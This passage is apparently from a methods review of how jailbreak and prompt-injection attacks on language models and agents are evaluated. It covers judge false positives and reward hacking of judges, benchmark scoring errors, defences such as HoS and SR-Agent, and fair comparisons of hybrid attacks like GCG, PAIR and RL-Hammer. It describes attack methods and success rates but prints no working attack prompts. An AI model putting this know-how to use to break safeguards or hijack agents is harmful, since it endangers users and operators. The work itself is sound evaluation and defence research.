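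Reinforcement learning also selects for attacks that the judge wrongly marks as successful, because they earn the same reward as real successes. If the same judge scores the final test, the reward hacking described earlier makes the test result wrong too.

The judge that guided the search or training should not also decide which attacks succeeded, though it did both in the REINFORCE-GCG runs by Geisler and colleagues. A second judge that makes different mistakes would reject nearly all of the attacks that the first wrongly counted as successes.

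If a second judge also reads all 50 replies and one positive verdict is enough to count the attack as successful, its false positives accumulate over repeated attempts too. One solution is to let the first judge pick the most promising reply and show the second judge only that one. Generation Exploitation did this, but its two judges had the same kind of training on similar data, so they probably made similar mistakes.

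In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. The replies came from four open models under plain repeated prompting and four attacks: GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR and best-of-N sampling. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest once each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed.

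A judge called JailJudge was worse at telling harmful replies from harmless ones when the attack was REINFORCE-GCG rather than plain GCG. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored a harmful reply above a harmless one 64% of the time for plain GCG and 48% of the time for REINFORCE-GCG, where guessing gives 50%. You would expect this if optimising against one judge produces replies that fool other judges too. But the result covers only one judge and one model, and the replies to REINFORCE-GCG may simply have been harder to classify.

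Voting among several judges didn't help much because they often agreed on the wrong answer. One judge was right on only 17% of the replies that all the others got wrong.

### Different attacks cause different mistakes

The target may respond to a garbled GCG string with equally garbled text. Such a reply contains no refusal, and it may repeat enough words from the request to look like an answer. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks using odd strings therefore produce more false positives. They mention a classifier that flagged replies containing only a special end-of-text token.

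Fluent attacks cause other judging mistakes. A prompt that asks for a story may produce one in which a character announces a crime but never explains how to commit it. A judge that scores by subject matter will count this story as harmful, while a judge trained on direct answers may miss a story that contains real instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show how large these effects can be. The table gives the average success rate of five of their attacks across the three models. The persuasion attack rewrites the request using arguments that might convince a person.

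| Attack | Keyword check | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. On Vicuna-7B, 31 of the 50 replies that the classifier's procedure selected just translated the request back into English. They contained neither a refusal nor any help.

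The second and third rows compare token search (GCG) with attacks that a language model writes (PAIR). PAIR beats GCG by about 25 points under the keyword check and the classifier, but loses by 6 points under Qwen3. The attacks also had different numbers of attempts, so none of the three columns is a fair ranking.

Qwen3 was not an independent judge of attack success, because it also generated the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search. Nobody had checked its judgments against human labels. Nguyen and colleagues disclose these limitations and recommend using a separate judge for the final evaluation.

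### Six judges against human labels

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 replies, including some refusals, from four models under five attacks, among them GCG and PAIR. JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies, with no refusals, from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. The sixth, HarmBench's classifier, is itself a trained model.

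The table shows three of the judges. F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are correct with the share of real successes that the judge finds.

| Judge | How it decides | F1, JailbreakQR | F1, JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each | 92.5% | 89.3% |
| StrongREJECT | Checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is | 89.8% | 85.0% |
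| JailbreakBench | Gives one overall verdict | 81.2% | 69.6% |

HarmBench's classifier scored 88.5% on the first set, close to StrongREJECT. JADES might have had an advantage on JailbreakQR because the same paper introduced both. But JADES also scored highest on JailMeter-Eva, which came from the developers of a rival judge.

Accuracy is misleadingly high on the second set. Only 73 of the 330 replies are real successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of its positive verdicts were right. It counted about 55 real successes and 30 false ones, so it would have overstated the attacks' success rate even though it missed 18 real successes.

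Even JADES has a false-positive rate of 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva. Over 50 independent attempts per case, that rate would produce at least one false success in 86% of cases. The share should be lower in real tests, because many failed attempts end in a plain refusal, which is easy to judge. But it would be close to 86% for an attack that usually avoids refusals but rarely gets useful answers.

These results appear to conflict with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, did only slightly better than chance. The difference comes mostly from which replies were tested. In that study, people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, and the main accuracy test used equal numbers of StrongREJECT's right and wrong verdicts. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would therefore have scored exactly 50%. The study shows that other judges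 can't reliably catch StrongREJECT's mistakes, but it doesn't show how accurate judges are on a normal mix of replies.

Mu's results are a reasonable guide for choosing a judge, but they don't include error rates for each attack, which an evaluator would need to correct a comparison between GCG and a trained attacker.

### Checking what an agent did

For prompt injection, a program can often replace the model judge. AgentDojo's programs inspect the simulated environment after the agent has finished, for example to see whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model judges partly because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. A precise program also produces no random false positives that would accumulate over 50 attempts, though a badly written one will be wrong in the same way every time.

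*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even though the user's own task often required the same tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by checking what the agent had told the tool to do, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

The same benchmark had also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injections but still counted those tests as attacks. Once Shaw corrected the problems, the attack success rate against one open model fell from 62.8% to 0%. The model may still not be robust, because zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and the attacks did not adapt to the model.

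Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found a similar error in Agent Security Bench, which added the attacker's tools to those the agent had chosen, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let GPT-4o choose its own tools, the success rate fell from 74% to 9%. The problems they describe in AgentDojo affect the user's task. Some injections overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails the task whether or not it obeys the attacker. Fixing this and some overly strict checks raised the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 61% to 72%.

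Even a bug-free program for checking success needs a sensible definition of success. If an agent tries to send money to the attacker but enters the wrong account number, the attack has failed, even though the agent was clearly following the attacker's instructions. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports a strict rate, which requires the right details and measures damage, and a relaxed rate, which also counts attempts and measures how often the attacker gains control. The relaxed rate can be much higher when the agent often makes such mistakes.

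A rate of zero can also mean that the agent did nothing. In the same experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a 0% attack success rate under its default instructions, but it often put off financial actions because the request left out details. The researchers added an instruction to act without asking for clarification. Publishing the share of user tasks completed helps readers spot this kind of inaction.

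An average over attacker goals can also hide large differences in harm. CAISI's 57% average covers both sending a harmless email and stealing the user's files for ransom, so CAISI reports each goal separately as well.

### What to publish

A reader needs the following to interpret a success rate:

- The number of attempts per case, the rule for stopping early and the target's sampling settings.
- The aggregation rule, in words. "The share of requests for which at least one of 50 replies was harmful" is clear, and "ASR@50" may not be.
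- The judge's exact version, instructions and score threshold, and the name of any judge that guided the attack or picked its best reply. For a program, the condition it checks and proof that the injections reached the agent.
- A human-checked sample of replies to each attack, including some that the judge marked as failures. The people checking shouldn't know which attack produced a reply.
- Intervals that reflect both the choice of test cases and the randomness of the attack.

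The human sample doesn't have to be huge. If people confirm 80 of 100 randomly chosen successes, the true share is probably between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to distinguish an attack whose successes are mostly real from one whose successes are mostly false. When there are many attempts per request, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several replies judged successful for each request, since one false alarm doesn't mean the others are false too.

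Small test sets give wide confidence intervals. The 50% success rate that Qwen3 reported on 50 requests has a 95% interval of about 37% to 63%. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attack cases per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 35% one. Many of the differences between attacks in this literature are much smaller than those 25 percentage points.

An interval computed over cases doesn't include the variation between training runs. Training the attacker again with a different random seed might produce a much better or worse one, as happened with the novelty bonus that Beutel and colleagues tried. An evaluator should therefore train the attacker several times, test every version on the same cases and publish each result. Three training runs with 100 cases each give 300 outcomes, but only three measurements of how well the training method works. The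 evaluator should also repeat GCG on the same cases with different random seeds and publish each result.

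## Matching access and testing whether the combination adds anything

A hybrid can beat both its components under the same judge and budget for reasons unrelated to combining them. It may have used the target's weights while the trained attacker received only text, or it may have started from strings that already worked. Evaluators should hold such conditions equal, or deliberately vary one of them, before crediting the combination with a gain.

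### What has to match

Access makes the biggest difference. *Heads of Security* introduces HoS, a defence that learns how much each of a model's attention heads should read from untrusted text, and applies it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. In the paper's main results, the best RL-Hammer attacker succeeded on 10% of 100 InjecAgent cases against the defended model, while a gradient-based token search succeeded on 90% of the same cases. To succeed, both attacks had to get the agent to make the attacker's chosen tool call first.

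These figures don't show that token search is the better method. The search used the model's weights and optimised a separate 120-token string for each test case, while the RL-Hammer attacker learned only from success and failure and did no further optimisation at test time. The 90% also counts a case as broken if any string saved during the search worked. The string the search would have returned worked in 84% of cases. A hybrid of the two attacks would also need the weights, so beating the RL-Hammer attacker would prove very little, and the hybrid would have to beat the search to show that combining them helps.

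Knowledge of the defence matters too. GPT-5.6-Sol developed that search over 50 rounds of automated research, while able to inspect the defended model's weights and HoS's learned settings. It started from a search in the *Claudini* library, which succeeded on only 2% of these cases with the same compute. But success on the undefended model also rose, from 31% to 95%, so much of the gain probably came from a better optimiser. Repeating the 50 rounds against the undefended model would show how much knowledge of HoS contributed.

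The attacker model should be the same size and have had the same safety training in every run. Ahmed and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna to write prompts for GCG with PAIR, but the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 to write puzzles for GCG with WordGame, so any difference between the two hybrids is partly due to the attacker models. Jha and colleagues chose Gemma as the attacker for LLM Stinger partly because it is "not overly cautious in its responses". That is a sensible choice, but an attacker that often refuses to write attacks would be a poor baseline for LLM Stinger.

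Starting strings can give a hybrid a similar advantage. LLM Stinger's attacker has seven published GCG strings in its prompt, while HarmBench's standard version of GCG starts from 20 exclamation marks. A fairer comparison would also start GCG from each of the seven strings.

The test goals should not appear in training, and a random split doesn't guarantee this. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the InjecAgent split that comes with the RL-Hammer code. Pairing 17 user tasks with 30 attacker instructions gives 510 cases, of which a random 310 are used for training. Each instruction appears in 17 cases, so practically every instruction in the test set also appears in training. The test therefore measures whether the attack works in new pairings of familiar tasks and instructions. To test new goals, an evaluator would have to hold out whole instructions,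 for example by training on 24 and testing on the other six.

Finally, the target has to run in the same set-up each time. In *Heads of Security*, adding a reminder of the user's task cut the success rate of a basic injection against undefended Llama-3.3-70B from 46% to 10%. With the same prompt format, the scoring program couldn't use at least 90% of Meta-SecAlign-70B's outputs and counted them all as failed attacks.

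### Replaying an attacker or training a new one

An evaluator who compares several defences can train one attacker and replay its attacks on all of them, or train a new attacker for each. Replaying measures transfer, or how well attacks work on a target the attacker wasn't trained against. Retraining measures adaptation, or how well the attacker can adjust to a particular target. Two defence papers from October 2026 used RL-Hammer in these different ways.

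The *Heads of Security* researchers did both. They trained an attacker against each main target, then tested every attacker on every target. In the Llama experiments, each attacker wrote its injections once and the researchers replayed them on all the models. These are the success rates for the GPT-OSS experiments, where SecAlign is the training method behind Meta-SecAlign-70B:

| Attacker trained against | Undefended GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With HoS | GPT-5.6-Luna |
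|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| With SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% | 6% |
| With HoS | 89% | 46% | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% | 36% |

The attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded 36% of the time, while the replayed attackers succeeded at most 6% of the time. An evaluator who only replayed attacks would have greatly overestimated Luna's robustness.

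The attacker trained against HoS did worse on HoS than the one trained against SecAlign. The researchers suggest that it had too few successes to learn from, and their training records support this. It succeeded on 3.2% of its training attempts against HoS, while the other attacker succeeded on 80.2% of its attempts against SecAlign. The problem was worse on Llama-3.3-70B, where the attacker's training success rate was 0.0% against HoS and 100.0% against the easy second target. Training against HoS gave it almost no signal, so its 0% success rate in the test is weak evidence that HoS is robust.

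These results are for medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At low effort, the attacker trained against HoS had a training success rate of 40.0%. It then succeeded against HoS 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the attacker trained against SecAlign, so adaptation did help once the attacker had enough successes to learn from. RL-Hammer therefore achieved a higher success rate against HoS than the 10% in the paper's abstract. HoS still resisted attacks much better than SecAlign at low effort, where the highest success rate against SecAlign was 82%.

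Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker for every target. Their defence, SR-Agent, fine-tunes an agent on explanations of why its own unsafe actions were worse than the correct ones. They trained two attackers with different random seeds against each target, and tested them after each of 20 passes through the training data. The table gives the average success rate of each pair:

| Target | After the last pass | Highest after any pass |
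|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| SR-Agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, undefended | 59.5% | 68.0% |
| SR-Agent, based on Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 21.5% |

SR-Agent was clearly harder for a newly trained attacker to beat than Meta-SecAlign-8B. But Wang and colleagues didn't replay the Meta-SecAlign attackers on SR-Agent, so we can't tell whether the low success rates reflect a strong defence or an attacker that ran out of successes to learn from, as happened with HoS. Replaying each attacker would have taken only 100 attempts to cover the test set, compared with about 49,600 to train one.

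The training may also have been too short. Success against Meta-SecAlign-8B was highest after the final pass, so it might have kept rising, and the *Heads of Security* attackers trained for twice as long. In the PISmith experiments, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against this same model on InjecAgent, with different training data and a hint in the attacker's prompt. Against SR-Agent, the attackers peaked earlier and then got worse. Reporting the peak would slightly overstate their success, because it picks the best result on the test set. Wang and colleagues could have used another 100 cases, set aside for validation, to choose which version of each attacker to test.

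An evaluator who has to report one number per defence should report the strongest attacker's result, whether that attacker was replayed or retrained. Each component of a hybrid should be treated the same way as its baseline. If the evaluator reruns the token search against each defence but compares the hybrid with a previously trained attacker, some of the hybrid's lead will come from adapting to the defence.

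### The runs to compare

With the conditions matched, five runs are enough to test most claims about a hybrid. Each gets the same total budget, including any training and failed runs:

1. The trained attacker alone.
2. The token search alone.
3. Both attacks run separately with half the budget each, counting a case as broken if either succeeds.
4. The hybrid.
5. The hybrid with its link removed.

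The first two runs show whether a single method would have made better use of the budget. The third, the union, is the most important baseline because it includes everything the two attacks can achieve without exchanging anything. An even split of the budget is simplest, but a different split might work better, and the evaluator can choose one on practice cases. The union submits at least two attacks per case, so the hybrid should get the same number of tries.

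The fifth run keeps both components and cuts only what passes between them. How to do this depends on the hybrid:

| What the link carries | Example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| An objective | REINFORCE-GCG | Give the search its usual affirmative target |
| Training data | LLM Stinger | Replace the GCG strings with unoptimised ones of the same length |
| A prompt for the search to extend | EnJa | Add a string that the search optimised for a different prompt |

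Deleting the string in a chain like EnJa tests whether the string helps at all, while replacing it with a string from another prompt tests whether the search had to be run on this particular prompt. Both tests are worth running if the budget allows.

A union of two methods can also find more cases just because it includes a second attempt. To check for this, the evaluator can run the trained attacker twice with different random seeds, at half the budget each. If the second run adds as many new cases as the token search did, the search contributes no more than a second attempt would.

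### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a hybrid on 200 invented cases. With half the budget each, the trained attacker breaks 120 cases and the token search breaks 90. They have 70 cases in common, so their union is

$$120 + 90 - 70 = 140.$$

The hybrid breaks 146 cases with the full budget. A paper that compared it with the trained attacker would report a gain of 26 cases, or 13 percentage points. But running the token search as well as the trained attacker would have gained 20 of those cases, so combining the methods added only 6, or 3 percentage points. If the trained attacker alone breaks 150 cases with the full budget, those 6 cases don't justify using the hybrid.

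The next question is whether 6 cases could be chance. Both methods attacked the same 200 cases, so the evaluator can compare them case by case:

| | Union succeeds | Union fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Hybrid succeeds** | 132 | 14 |
| **Hybrid fails** | 8 | 46 |

The 178 cases where the results agree don't help to show which method is better. That leaves 22 cases, of which 14 fell only to the hybrid and 8 only to the union. If the methods were equally good, each of these 22 would be like a coin flip. The exact paired test, also called the exact McNemar test, calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 in either direction:

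$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{22}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22} \approx 0.29.$$

A difference at least this large would appear about 29% of the time by chance. A rough 95% interval for the hybrid's gain over the union runs from −2 to +8 percentage points, so the hybrid could be slightly worse or noticeably better. With 22 disagreements, $p$ falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 17 to 5.

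The same data would look much stronger if the hybrid were compared with the trained attacker alone instead of with the union. Suppose that of the 8 cases the hybrid missed, the trained attacker had broken 6 and only the search had broken the other 2. Then the hybrid broke 32 cases that the trained attacker missed, and missed 6 that the trained attacker broke. The same test gives a $p$ of about 0.00002, which is very strong evidence that the hybrid beats the trained attacker. But the union also beats the trained attacker, so this result doesn't show that the combination adds anything.

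Gains of this size are hard to detect. If the true rates matched the example, with only the hybrid succeeding on 7% of cases and only the union succeeding on 4%, an evaluator would need nearly 1,000 cases for an 80% chance of getting $p$ below 0.05. Most of the experiments on hybrids used between 50 and 200 cases.

Adding more cases also won't reduce the effect of luck in training. *Heads of Security* reports training two attackers against Meta-SecAlign-70B, with training success rates of 53.6% and 87.2%. On 200 cases, a gap that size would be about 67 cases, more than ten times the hybrid's gain in the example. The evaluator therefore needs to repeat the whole comparison with several trained attackers and check that the hybrid beats the union in most of the repeats.

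### Which comparisons the published papers ran

The papers on combined attacks ran some of these comparisons, but usually not the ones that would isolate the combination:

| Attack | Useful comparisons in the paper | Main comparisons missing |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE-GCG | Ordinary GCG with the same search settings; the new objective in only one part of the search | Equal compute on the full set of 200 requests |
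| LLM Stinger | GCG and 14 other attacks, but without equal numbers of tries | The seven starting strings alone; the attacker without reinforcement learning; the attacker without the strings |
| GCG with PAIR | PAIR alone, using older prompts from other researchers | GCG alone; new PAIR prompts with the same number of tries; an unoptimised token |
| GCG with WordGame | WordGame alone | GCG alone; an unoptimised string |
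| EnJa | GCG alone; the chain without its hand-written connector | The chain without its optimised string |
| AmpleGCG | The search's own saved strings, with the same number of tries | A time comparison that includes the searches behind the training data |
| GPT-2 trained on GCG strings, then by reinforcement learning | One GCG string alone | Reinforcement learning without the GCG strings |

Geisler and colleagues deserve the most credit because they changed the objective but kept the number of tokens, steps and candidates the same. The new objective is therefore the obvious explanation for the higher success rate at an equal number of steps. They also tested it separately for proposing swaps and for choosing between candidates, and it seemed to help even when used only to propose swaps. The main weakness of their comparison is the unequal compute, which they checked on only 50 requests.

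AdvPrompter's warm start on an easier model is another fairly clean test, because Paulus and colleagues ran the same learner with and without it. The warm start needed extra computation, but a small difference in budget is unlikely to explain the roughly sixfold gain on Llama 2.

Jha and colleagues checked the target's replies by hand to make sure that LLM Stinger's successes weren't just scoring errors by its judge. The check makes the successes more believable but doesn't show whether they came from the published strings, the reinforcement learning or the extra tries.

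Ahmed and colleagues changed the attacks they combined. In their PAIR hybrid, PAIR inserts tokens step by step instead of writing a whole new prompt each round, so the hybrid differs from the PAIR baseline in more than the added GCG token. In their WordGame hybrid, they removed some distracting questions because these would have stopped the target's reply from starting with GCG's affirmative phrase. The WordGame baseline would need the same change for the comparison to isolate GCG's effect.

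Neither Jha and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues report the union of the separate attacks, although it is often the easiest baseline to add. Once an evaluator has run both components on the same cases with suitable budgets, calculating the union takes only the record of which cases each one broke. *Heads of Security* doesn't report the union either, but it tested RL-Hammer and the token search on the same 100 InjecAgent cases. The search broke 90 of them with HoS in place, so adding RL-Hammer could have raised the total by at most ten.
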